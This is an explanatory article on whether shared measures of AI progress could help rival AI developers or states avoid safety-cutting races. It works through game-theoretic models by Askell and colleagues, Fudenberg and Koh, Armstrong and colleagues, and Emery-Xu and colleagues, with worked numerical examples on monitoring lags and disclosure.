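# Shared measures of AI progress as a way to restrain races between rival developers and states

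## What a shared measure of AI progress is, and where the idea comes from

A shared measure of AI progress is an indicator of how far artificial intelligence has advanced that rival developers or states all accept as correct. Its advocates hope it could help rivals slow down together. They worry about races in AI development because a developer in a hurry has reason to spend less time testing what it builds. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, warned in January 2017 of a "harmful race to the finish where corner-cutting starts happening and safety gets cut". He expected the problem to be hard to solve between national governments. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale and Oxford, quoted the remark in his slides on AI governance.

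If every party could see the same measurements of AI progress, each might find it safer to hold back, because it would know whether the others were holding back too. Whether this works depends on why developers race.

### Why developers race when none of them wants to

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treat the race as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, yet each party believes it does better by not cooperating. In their narrow sense of the word, a company cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety, security and the study of its systems' social effects, and it defects if it lets that investment fall. Two companies that cooperate can still compete in everything else.

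A company that cuts its safety work to move faster improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs too. Once they all have, their positions are roughly the same as before, but their systems are riskier.

The trap is easier to see with two developers, A and B, who can each be careful or rush. The numbers below are illustrative. Higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first in each pair.

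| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A rushes** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both developers like joint caution best. But a developer that is careful alone gets nothing, so A's choice depends on the probability, p, that A assigns to B being careful. Caution gives A an average of 4p, and rushing gives 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Caution is therefore better only if p is above two-thirds. If A thinks the chances are even, A will rush, and B will reason the same way about A, though neither is reckless. *Shaping economic incentives for collaborative AGI* says that people easily end up with "a rational incentive to do something that nobody wants".

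The result depends on the numbers. If rushing past a careful rival is worth 5 instead of 3, A does better by rushing whatever B does, so even certainty that B will be careful gives A no reason to be careful too. Game theorists call the game in the table a stag hunt and the harsher version a prisoner's dilemma. Good information about the rival can be enough to make both players careful in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma A must also be able to respond when B rushes, so that rushing no longer benefits B. Askell and colleagues note that when the same players meet repeatedly, the threat of retaliation and the promise of reciprocity can make a prisoner's dilemma look more like a stag hunt. But players can retaliate only against breaches they notice, and a shared measure might help them notice.

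Both games assume that being first is worth a lot, which may be wrong. Askell and colleagues concede that companies that enter a market late often do better than the pioneers, since they can use the pioneers' research and know more about what customers want. They also doubt that AI development has a finishing line. It may be a perpetual contest to stay ahead, in which developers would still feel pressure to hurry but no single moment would settle who wins.

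Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not race each other to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulators, courts and customers, who make established industries bear much of the cost of unsafe products. They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI, partly because buyers cannot judge how safe a complex system is, and developers and regulators may struggle to judge it as well. The lack of good measurement therefore contributes to the problem.

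The fear of being careful alone also appears in public debate. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* reports the objection that a slowdown would mostly hold back the United States, while people elsewhere would go fast and take the lead. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, is less convinced that coordination is hard. She points to people who appear to give in to arms-race pressure while saying that AI poses a huge and imminent risk. If they mean what they say, their payoffs may be closer to the stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma, and they mainly lack confidence in one another.

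### What to measure, and for what purpose

A progress measure is a number or graded level that tracks AI capability, AI safety or the speed of AI development. It becomes a shared measure when rivals accept what counts as progress, how testers measure it and the result they get. No authority stands above the rivals to settle these matters, so they have to agree among themselves, including on whose data to use.

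Agreeing on a definition is not enough. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) recorded results on bAbI, a set of simple reading-comprehension tasks from Facebook. Software had solved the tasks when it could learn from 10,000 examples of each, but not when it had only 1,000. Two rivals could therefore agree to use bAbI as their measure and still disagree in good faith about whether machines had passed.

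Rivals also have to choose what to track. A capability measure tracks what AI systems can do, such as how long a programming task they can finish without help. Rivals would use it to judge who is ahead and how dangerous the frontier (the most capable systems in existence, including unreleased ones) might be. A safety measure tracks how well people can keep such systems within limits, or how reliably they can find a system's faults before it does damage. Capability can rise quickly while safety barely improves, so a measure of one is a poor guide to the other.

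A shared measure can also track progress towards outcomes that both rivals want. Two states might count deaths from a disease that both are using AI to fight, or the power their grids save with AI's help. A rival that trails in capability reveals little by publishing such figures, and both sides can welcome an improvement in them. But the figures provide very little information about danger, since two countries could be curing diseases together while racing towards hazardous systems.

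What rivals need from a measure also depends on how they use it. The least demanding use is to inform everyone how far AI has advanced, leaving each party to act on that knowledge as it likes. A rough estimate is often enough for this.

A measure can also set a common trigger, a level fixed in advance at which a party must act, for example by pausing development or admitting inspectors. No developer then has to decide alone when to be cautious. But a trigger requires more than a rough estimate, because a party that wants to continue has an incentive to dispute whether the level has been reached.

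Showing compliance is harder still. To check whether a rival has kept a particular promise, the parties need figures on that rival's own systems, including hidden ones, and reason to believe those figures when their source may gain by distorting them. A public test of released models can inform people well but be almost useless for checking compliance, because it doesn't cover the systems a developer keeps in-house.

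### Where the idea comes from

One early statement of the idea comes from an online discussion about funding for AI safety research. A participant described a draft on measuring progress towards "shared agreed outcomes", as a way for potentially competitive powers to coordinate and avoid arms races. The participant had sent the draft to a few people who worked on AI metrics and risk, hoping to find collaborators, but found none. After learning that Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, was looking at something similar and was much better placed to act on it, the participant moved on to another question.

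People were trying to measure AI around then, though for other reasons. Clark and Miles Brundage, later one of Askell's co-authors, had put together a collection of AI progress measurements. In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, merged that collection with several others in a public notebook and asked machine-learning researchers to send corrections, missing results and new problems. EFF wanted to know which kinds of AI it should start to deal with on legal, political and technical safety grounds, and its announcement doesn't mention races or rivals.

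The notebook's structure is still useful. Eckersley and Nasser separated a problem (an important category of task, such as understanding an image) from a metric (one way of testing progress on it) and a measurement (one system's score at one time). They also classed some problems by whether most capable humans can do them, only the very best humans or organisations can, or none can. They called this human standard very arbitrary but at least familiar.

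Some of their entries show how hard it is to keep a measure consistent. The Loebner Prize, a yearly contest in which programs try to pass for human in conversation, had to change its questions every year, so its scores were not stable over time. In machine translation, human judgments are the most meaningful, but they are expensive and difficult to replicate, so researchers rely widely on automatic scores.

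EFF's project was active during 2017. Nobody has updated it since, and EFF keeps the page as an archive. It informed readers by collecting published results, but no company or government had committed to act on them. An agreement that required action at a set level of progress would need a steadier source of measurements than a volunteer catalogue with outside funding.

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments test AI systems already in use for harm, follow research through publications and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems), and judge how mature the capabilities most relevant to policy had become. It distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement over time. Monitoring would let a government compare trends. If it found that AI tools for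 attacking computer systems were developing much faster than tools for defending them, it could try to correct the balance.

Some evidence suggests that a published figure can change a company's behaviour without a new law. In 2018, the Gender Shades project found that commercial face-analysis systems from IBM, Microsoft and other companies worked better for some genders and skin types than for others, and IBM updated its system to reduce the bias. This is encouraging, but it was an easy case because IBM could fix its product without giving up a lead over anyone, whereas a developer that slows down at the frontier may have to give up its lead.

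Two features of the proposal limit its use against races. First, governments would see only what an ordinary customer could see, plus the open research literature, because Whittlestone and Clark did not ask for privileged access to companies. This leaves out unreleased systems, which matter most if rivals are to watch the frontier. Second, each government would use the measurements for its own purposes. Whittlestone and Clark suggested comparing the strength of different countries' AI sectors, and one of their pilot projects would have assessed a country's competitiveness in key areas of research. A government could use such figures to reassure itself about a rival, but it could as easily use them to decide where to spend more to catch up.

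They advised governments to begin with small pilot projects, but the advice was not binding. They predicted that if governments did not build this capacity, the private sector would fund its own measurement schemes to serve narrow commercial interests. That would be a serious defect in a shared measure, because a rival has little reason to accept one that its competitor paid for.

### Which conditions for cooperation a measure could change

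Askell and colleagues derive five factors that make cooperation likelier, and each corresponds to a quantity in the two-developer example.

- **High trust:** each developer is more confident that the other will be careful (a higher p).
- **Shared upside:** joint caution is worth more (the 4).
- **Low exposure:** being careful alone costs less (the 0).
- **Low advantage:** rushing past a careful rival gains less (the 3).
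- **Shared downside:** joint rushing is worth less (the 2).

In the stag hunt above, changing any one of the four payoffs by one point in the helpful direction lowers the confidence A needs from two-thirds to one-half. So a measure could make a difference without transforming the situation.

A shared measure could change trust more directly than any other factor. Askell and colleagues argue that a company can raise others' confidence by giving them information about its intentions and actions, and that trust and distrust both tend to reinforce themselves. If the measure shows a rival rushing, trust will fall, even if the reading is wrong. Askell and colleagues see some value in a degree of forgiveness because it can keep a single error from starting a spiral of distrust.

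Exposure and advantage both depend on the monitoring lag, the time between a rival's advance and the moment others can observe it. If B breaks its word and A finds out after a month instead of a year, B has only a month's head start before A can respond, and A loses less by having been careful alone. A measure with a short lag could reduce both, though one published once a year might do almost nothing in a fast-moving field.

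A measure doesn't change how bad a disaster would be or how much developers would gain from cooperating, so it can affect the shared downside and the shared upside only by changing what developers believe about them. Those beliefs may still matter, because Askell and colleagues define all these values relative to what the parties believe. They also warn that less cautious companies may underrate the risks, which makes cautious companies expect betrayal. Credible evidence that capability had advanced further than safety could correct that mistake, but a developer who already understood the danger and still preferred to race would learn nothing new from it.

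Askell and colleagues also expect close competition to make cooperation harder, because a small lead is then worth more to whoever takes it. This is a reason to be careful about what a measure reveals, since rivals who discover that they are nearly level may speed up.

The best argument for a shared measure may lie in what the paper's model leaves out. The model treats caution as all or nothing, and assumes that companies defect on purpose and that each side understands perfectly what the other is doing. In practice, companies invest in safety to different degrees, and some may fall short without realising it. If an agreement is vague, there may be no clear point at which a company has broken it, so the others have nothing definite to respond to. The paper's own standard for responsible development is that risks should be at levels most people would consider tolerable, and two honest companies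 could argue for years about whether they meet it. An agreed number would give them a definite limit, which each could also use to check its own conduct.

A limit on AI development needs someone who can act when a company exceeds it. Askell and colleagues compare two schemes of self-regulation, Responsible Care in the American chemical industry and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice among them. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation. They suggest this may be because it has an agreement with a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the programme and impose meaningful sanctions, while Responsible Care had no such backing.

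## How a shared measure can make holding back pay

When no regulator can punish a developer for racing, only its rivals can, and they do it by racing too. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, work out when the threat of such retaliation is enough to keep two profit-seeking firms at a safe speed. Their paper opens with a September 2026 call by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for developers to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. He called this pacing the frontier.

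In the stag hunt between developers A and B, each chose once between being careful and rushing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose a speed at every moment, so each can respond to the other. The danger also changes over time, because it depends on how far AI is ahead of safety.

### A race against a rising safety level

Each firm's capability grows at a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). The frontier is the leading firm's capability. The safety level, the highest capability that existing safety methods and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A firm that develops at speed g keeps pace with the safety level, and a firm that races pulls away from it at speed 1 − g.

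The distance D is the frontier minus the safety level. While D is zero or negative, there is no danger. Once D is positive, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard is the rate at which disasters strike. A constant hazard of 0.9 means a 59% chance of disaster within one unit of time. The hazard may jump as soon as the frontier passes the safety level, and it may keep rising as D grows. Because the hazard depends on D, firms that pause with the frontier above the safety level remain in danger until safety catches up.

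At any moment, a firm with capability A₁ whose rival has capability A₂ earns a profit of e^(αA₁ − βA₂). The parameter α sets how fast profit grows with the firm's own capability, and β sets how fast it shrinks as the rival improves. Fudenberg and Koh assume α is larger than β, so both firms gain if they advance together. A discount rate, r, makes later profits worth less than earlier ones.

Only the leader's capability affects the danger. If two firms are equally capable and one slows down alone, it gives up profit without reducing the danger, because the other firm takes the lead.

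### When racing lasts, when pacing lasts, and when both can

Suppose both firms start at the safety level. If they pace along it forever, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) and there is no risk. Measured against its starting profit, each firm's future is then worth

1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If both race forever, profits grow faster, at the rate α − β, but a disaster may end them. The hazard λ works like an addition to the discount rate, so racing is worth

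1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

When the hazard varies with D, λ stands for the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount.

Fudenberg and Koh compare the hazard λ with two cutoffs. The lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), is the extra growth that two firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. If λ is below it, racing is worth more than pacing, and pacing cannot last. A firm that races from the safety level is guaranteed at least the joint-racing value, because its rival cannot overtake it and a slower rival only increases its profit. The rival therefore has no threat that could keep it at the safety level.

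The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α. It comes from the case of a firm that is ahead, is exactly at the safety level, and faces a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to speed g, it is safe until the rival catches up, but it gives up growth in its own capability worth (1 − g)α. The parameter β doesn't appear because the rival advances just as fast either way. When the hazard is above this cutoff, the period of safety is worth more to the leader than the growth it gives up, so it slows down even though it expects the rival to keep racing. Racing by both firms is then no longer an equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm can gain by changing only its own behaviour).

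Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. This is the stag hunt again, now derived from profits and danger.

The pacing equilibrium allows a good deal of racing. A firm that is behind races until it catches the leader. Tied firms race while they are below the safety level, pace when they reach it, and pause if they are slightly above it. If they are too far above it, they keep racing, because they would lose more than they gain by waiting for safety to catch up.

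### A worked example

In one illustration, Fudenberg and Koh set α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, which puts the lower cutoff at 0.5 and the upper cutoff at 1.0. They set the effective hazard at 0.9, between the two cutoffs, where joint pacing and joint racing can both last. Joint pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.40, and joint racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or 0.3448. Each firm would gain about 16% if both moved from racing to pacing.

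In the illustration, the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to D. One firm is at the safety level with a lead of 0.10. If it slows to speed 0.5 while its rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race as well. The safe interval is worth about 0.150 to the leader and the race that follows about 0.189, for a total of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. A leader that expects its rival to race regardless should therefore not slow down, even though it would prefer both to slow down.

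However, the leader loses little by trying. If the rival starts pacing once it draws level, the same slowdown is worth about 0.370 to the leader. Slowing down is therefore the better choice if the leader thinks there is at least a 17% chance that the rival will join in. Both figures are calculated from the paper's formulas and do not appear in the paper. They hold only if the leader can see at once whether the rival has slowed and can resume racing without penalty or delay.

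### How the monitoring lag changes the answer

Fudenberg and Koh assume a fixed monitoring lag, L, during which a new system stays hidden. When the firm releases the system, it begins to earn profit and create risk, and the rival sees it.

To deter cheating, each firm paces as long as it has always paced and has seen no sign that the other has raced. Otherwise it races forever. A firm that starts racing can do so for L units of time before its rival reacts, which gives it a lead of L(1 − g). The rival can then match its speed but never catch up, so the cheating firm keeps its lead until a disaster occurs.

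B(L) is the value of breaking away when the lag is L. It is the profit earned while the rival is still pacing, plus the profit from a race with a permanent lead. It grows with the lag, and pacing lasts only if B(L) is no higher than the value of pacing, which is 0.40 here. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the paper's formula reduces to

B(L) = 1/2.4 − e^(−2.4L) × (1/2.4 − 1/2.9).

With no lag, this gives 0.345, so cheating isn't worthwhile. The value rises towards 0.417 as the lag L grows, reaching 0.40 when L is about 0.61. The example has to use a constant hazard because the paper proves its cutoff for the lag only when the hazard stays below the upper cutoff, and a hazard that keeps growing with D eventually exceeds that upper cutoff.

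The table repeats the calculation for other hazards to show how much the result can vary. Its figures come from putting the example's parameters into the paper's formulas, and the paper does not report them.

| Constant hazard | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.400 | none is short enough |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.400 | 0.09 |
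| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.400 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.400 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | 0.333 or less | 0.400 | any |

When the hazard rises by half, from 0.6 to 0.9, the tolerable lag grows sevenfold. Quick measurement therefore matters most when the danger is only just high enough to make pacing attractive. If the danger is very high, firms hold back for their own sake, and how soon they would catch a cheat matters little.

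The lag of 0.61 is measured in the model's unit of time, which could be any length. If one unit is ten years, the firms in the example discount the future at 30% a year, face a hazard of 9% a year, and could tolerate a lag of about six years. If one unit is a single year, their discount rate is 300% a year, which few firms would use. Nobody has fitted the parameters to real companies, so the model supports the claim that a limit exists but gives no estimate of its length.

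A shorter lag does not remove the bad outcome either. In this version of the model, two evenly matched firms can get stuck in a race whatever the hazard or the lag, because neither can reduce the danger by slowing down alone.

### What a measure would add

Both firms in the model know the distance D exactly and base their decisions on it. Real developers do not know D. If only one of them thinks the frontier has reached the safety level, the other will race in good faith, and under the rule above both will then race forever. An agreed measurement of D would prevent this, if anyone can measure the safety level well enough.

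The reading would also have to come early, because even an accurate measure could change nothing if it reported only after the frontier had moved well past the safety level. By the same formulas, at a constant hazard of 0.9, pausing above the safety level is worthwhile only while D is below about 0.06, which is the distance safety covers in about 0.12 units of time. If the firms learn that they have passed the safety level only after D exceeds that threshold, each does better by racing on, and they have lost the chance to pace.

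A measure can also shorten the lag, but only if it covers systems that a developer has not released. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by admitting an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with lasting access to the company. Such a commitment would help a firm that wants to pace, because its rival would have less reason to fear a secret lead. In the example, cutting the lag from 0.7 to 0.5 would make pacing possible at a hazard of 0.9 but would make no difference at a hazard of 0.8.

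When racing and pacing can both last, the theory doesn't predict which one the firms will settle into. A common trigger could help them settle into pacing, because a reading at the agreed level would signal to each firm that the other was about to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh do not model such a signal, so this use of a measure is plausible but is not one of their results. Judging by the 17% in the worked example, the signal might not need to be very persuasive, at least for a firm with a small lead that can see its rival clearly.

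A shared measure helps much less when the hazard is low. Below the lower cutoff, firms prefer to race and would do so even with perfect information. Such a hazard can still be high by ordinary standards. In the example, a constant hazard of 0.4 means a 33% chance of disaster in every unit of time, so firms that race forever are certain to meet disaster eventually. They race anyway because growth in profits makes up for the risk to those profits. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own losses, and they point out that firms would find it easier to pace if they also cared about the harm to society.

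Changing the firms' behaviour in this range would take something other than information, such as faster progress in safety. If g were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 0.4 and 0.8. Pacing would then just become possible at a constant hazard of 0.4, and at 0.9 racing would stop being an equilibrium in the version without a lag. Safety work therefore reduces the growth that firms give up by pacing, in addition to its direct benefits. But if the hazard grows in proportion to D, and slowly enough, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as AI can.

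Firms could also cooperate in ways that are bad for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh show that if firms are patient enough, with r + λ below α, taking turns racing beyond the safety level can be worth more to both than pacing. Each tolerates the other's turn because its own will come, and either would race forever if the other broke the pattern. Good monitoring would also help them keep to this bargain. The worked example rules out this arrangement, since r + λ is 3.9 and α is 2, but the result shows that a stable agreement between developers may not be safe.

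### When faster monitoring helps and when it backfires

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined in, and he replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these remarks and examines what happens when firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped, or doubt that it would ever stop.

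Unlike in the pacing model, a firm that stops cannot start again, and the danger comes from advancing the technology, so the danger ends as soon as every firm has stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and growing danger eventually outweighs the gain from further progress, the race always ends by the point where a firm would stop even if it believed its rival's technology would never improve again. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and will then prefer to stop too.

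Delay in noticing that a rival has stopped weakens this reasoning. The firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. In the paper's numerical example, which uses different parameters from the pacing example, stopping together is worth 10 and racing forever is worth about 1.2. Even so, if a firm takes more than 15 units of time on average to notice that its rival has stopped, perpetual racing is an equilibrium, because neither firm gains by stopping first.

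With quicker detection, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would like the other to stop first. Both therefore hold out, and the frontier goes past the point where it would have stopped under perfect monitoring. Once detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot is of the same order as the average detection delay, so a quicker measure directly limits how far the technology advances into danger.

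Doubts about the rival complicate this. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm might be one that never stops, whatever the danger, and that neither knows whether its rival is. If both think it very unlikely that the other would ever stop, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. If both are confident enough that the other is willing to stop, the chance that two firms that are both willing race forever is small and shrinks as confidence grows. At confidence levels in between, stopping at once and racing forever are both possible.

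Faster detection helps one way of stopping and undermines another. If one firm stops first and relies on the other to follow, quick detection makes stopping safer because the other firm can respond sooner. If both plan to stop at the same time, quick detection makes it tempting for each to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, since a firm loses less by waiting when proof arrives sooner. If both firms reason this way, neither stops.

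In the paper's example, if each firm sees about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop, stopping together is possible when detection takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average. Between about 2.3 and 0.6 units, every equilibrium is a race. Below about 0.6 units, a firm gains by stopping first, and cooperation becomes possible again. An agreement that improved monitoring from slow to moderately fast could therefore remove the chance of cooperation.

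Faster detection is therefore not always better, but the range in which it does this damage is narrow. By the paper's formulas, this happens in the example only if each firm puts the chance that its rival would stop at between roughly 7% and 12%. Above that range, faster detection helps or does no harm. Below about 5%, no speed of detection prevents a race. These percentages are low because stopping together is so valuable in the example. With less extreme payoffs, the firms would need more confidence in each other. The result also depends on stopping being irreversible. A firm that could restart would risk less by stopping first, but its rival would then have to worry about the restart, a problem *Racing to Ruin* leaves to later work.

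### How far the assumptions hold

Both models have two firms. With perfect monitoring, the argument in *Racing to Ruin* for a limit on how far the race can go extends to any number of firms, since each firm that stops knows the others will see it and stop in turn. When monitoring is slow, restraint is likely to be harder to maintain in a larger group, because each firm has more rivals to watch and just one that keeps racing is enough to keep them all in danger. Fudenberg and Koh do not work out this case.

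Market size and the firms' resources can also matter. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Above a critical market size in the model, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk of catastrophe on one side of the critical size and lowers it on the other. A pacing agreement that two equal firms could sustain may therefore have different results in a market with a different structure.

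States may also behave differently from firms, although Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay about a 2026 paper by Roussel and colleagues, applies game theory to countries developing superintelligence and concludes that racing is not always a country's best choice, whatever its rival does. Like the pacing model, the essay concludes that self-interest alone can support restraint under some conditions. Those conditions may not hold between two particular governments, and a government may value security or prestige in ways that a profit formula does not capture.

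Treating capability as a single number is a larger simplification. In the model it is always clear who is ahead, and a follower that catches up has caught up in everything. Real systems can be strong at programming and weak at laboratory work, so two developers may each lead in a different field. They could then disagree about which should slow down first. A shared measure would have to combine several abilities into one figure, and each developer would want its own strengths to get more weight.

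In the model, safety also advances at a steady speed that everyone can observe, whatever the firms do. If safety researchers need access to the newest systems, a pause might slow their work too, and waiting would then help less than it does in the model. In the version with a lag, hidden systems are harmless until release, which is doubtful because a company can use a dangerous system internally long before it sells access to it. Fudenberg and Koh cite a 2026 assessment of such risks by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. If unreleased systems are already dangerous, a long lag keeps that danger out of sight as well as making cheating profitable.

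In these models, firms never misread a rival's conduct. Real measurements can be wrong, and under the rule that sustains pacing when there is a lag, a false alarm would set off a permanent race. A workable agreement would therefore need some forgiveness, which Askell and colleagues consider valuable, but this would also leave a little more room for cheating. In other models, where firms are uncertain about each other's progress, revealing that progress can itself make the race more dangerous.

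The hardest assumption to satisfy may be that both firms know how dangerous each value of D is and agree about it. Suppose instead that, with the parameters of the worked example, one firm believes the hazard is a constant 0.9 and the other believes it is a constant 0.4. The less worried firm values racing at 0.417 and pacing at 0.400, so it races. The more worried firm is level with it and cannot reduce the danger by slowing down alone, so it races too, although it believes both are making a mistake. Agreeing on how far the frontier has passed the safety level would not help them, because they would still disagree about how dangerous that distance is. The evidence has to convince the least worried developer, and nobody can observe an industry-ending disaster in advance to settle the disagreement.

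## When knowing a rival's progress speeds the race up

A developer that learns its rival is just behind may cut safety work to stay ahead. This is the most serious objection to a shared measure, because better measurement would not answer it. The harm could grow as the figures become more accurate and rivals trust them more.

### How teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expresses the objection as a mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Its score is its capability minus its precaution, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

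Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score, so capability usually decides the race when µ is 10, but recklessness can make up for any difference in capability when µ is below 1.

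Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. If the leader takes precaution s, the follower can win only by taking less than s − Δ, and its AI would work with at most that probability. If the follower lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. It prefers to lose as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, or equivalently, s is at most Δ/e. The leader can therefore take a precaution of up to Δ/e, capped at 1, without being overtaken. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 allows a precaution of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 allows complete precaution.

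If each team knows only its own capability, it cannot react to the gap between itself and its rivals. A team with capability x takes a precaution of x/(1 + e), again up to 1, so weak teams take the most risk. If the teams don't know even their own capability, they all choose the same precaution, µ/(2e), up to 1. Armstrong and colleagues think this last case was close to the real situation when they wrote, because research groups knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

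They plot the resulting risks as curves. The percentages below come from putting numbers into their formulas, for two teams with an enmity of 1.

| µ | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |

Real developers already know much about their own systems, so publishing a shared measure would mostly move them from private knowledge (the third column) to public knowledge (the fourth). When µ is 2, this raises the chance of disaster from 33% to 42%. When µ is 10, it multiplies the chance by about seven. The increase occurs because a high risk under private knowledge requires a weak winner, and therefore two weak teams, while under public knowledge the teams only have to be close, which is more likely. A developer may also learn its own position from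 a benchmark, and in the model that knowledge is dangerous too.

Enmity can reverse the result. If enmity (e) and capability (µ) are both 0.5, publication lowers the risk from 78% to 67%. By the same formulas, at this level of enmity, publication raises the risk only if µ is above about 1.7. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share more when both capability and enmity are low, and to keep their knowledge private when either is higher. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

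A close rival and a distant one can respond very differently to the same table. Suppose three teams, A, B and C, have capabilities of 1.6, 1.4 and 0.6, with µ at 2 and enmity at 1. When each team knows only its own capability, its precaution under the three-team formula is a third of that capability. A wins with a precaution of 0.53, so the chance of disaster is 47%.

Now someone publishes all three figures. C sees that it would score only 0.6 without any precautions, which A can match while taking complete precautions, so C has no reason to rush. But A and B both see that B is only 0.2 behind A. A can now take a precaution of only 0.2 without falling behind, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If A and C had been the only teams, publishing the figures would have cut the risk from 20% to zero.

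### When disclosure raises the risk and when it lowers it

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Research usually involves more luck than that. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the model but let the weaker side win sometimes. Two states race for a dangerous military technology, such as a biological weapon or a powerful AI, and a state whose score is ahead by k wins with probability

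1 / (1 + exp(−mk)).

The parameter m sets how decisive the race is. When m is zero, each state has an even chance of winning whatever it does. As m grows, the race approaches one that the state with the higher score always wins.

Decisiveness, m, determines how much a state can raise its chance of winning by cutting corners. If two states are level and one cuts its precautions by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% when m is 2, and to 65% when m is 6. The model's payoffs imply that two states that know they are exactly level each take precautions of 2/(em), up to a maximum of 1, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0.9, they take full precautions when m is 2, but only 0.37 when m is 6 and 0.22 when m is 10. Even level rivals can therefore safely know each other's positions if luck plays a large enough part in who wins.

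Emery-Xu and colleagues find that disclosure leads states to compete less when it reveals a wide gap and to take more risk when it reveals a narrow one. Unless the race is highly decisive, the first effect is larger and disclosure lowers the overall risk. In their main illustration, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, disclosure lowers the risk when decisiveness (m) is below 6 and raises it when m is above 6. High decisiveness alone does not make disclosure harmful, as the example with e and µ at 0.5 shows. Capability must also matter enough relative to corner-cutting, and this threshold is lower when the rivals are more hostile.

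Decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that effort would produce a bomb. Publication that is safe early in a race could therefore become dangerous near the end. A measure might contribute to the change if developers see scores rising steadily and conclude that a little more effort will reliably win.

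Emery-Xu and colleagues also give two historical cases. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The American government, which had not treated speed as a priority, hurried its own programme and launched a satellite in January 1958. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret by 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals.

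Secrecy had worse results with long-range missiles. In the late 1950s the Soviet leadership exaggerated its missile force, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States began to build quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible Soviet figures might have prevented the race. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of its build-up came after it learned this. These cases make both effects plausible, but they cannot show which is more common, because there is only one example of each combination of gap and secrecy.

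### Why repeated choices change the answer

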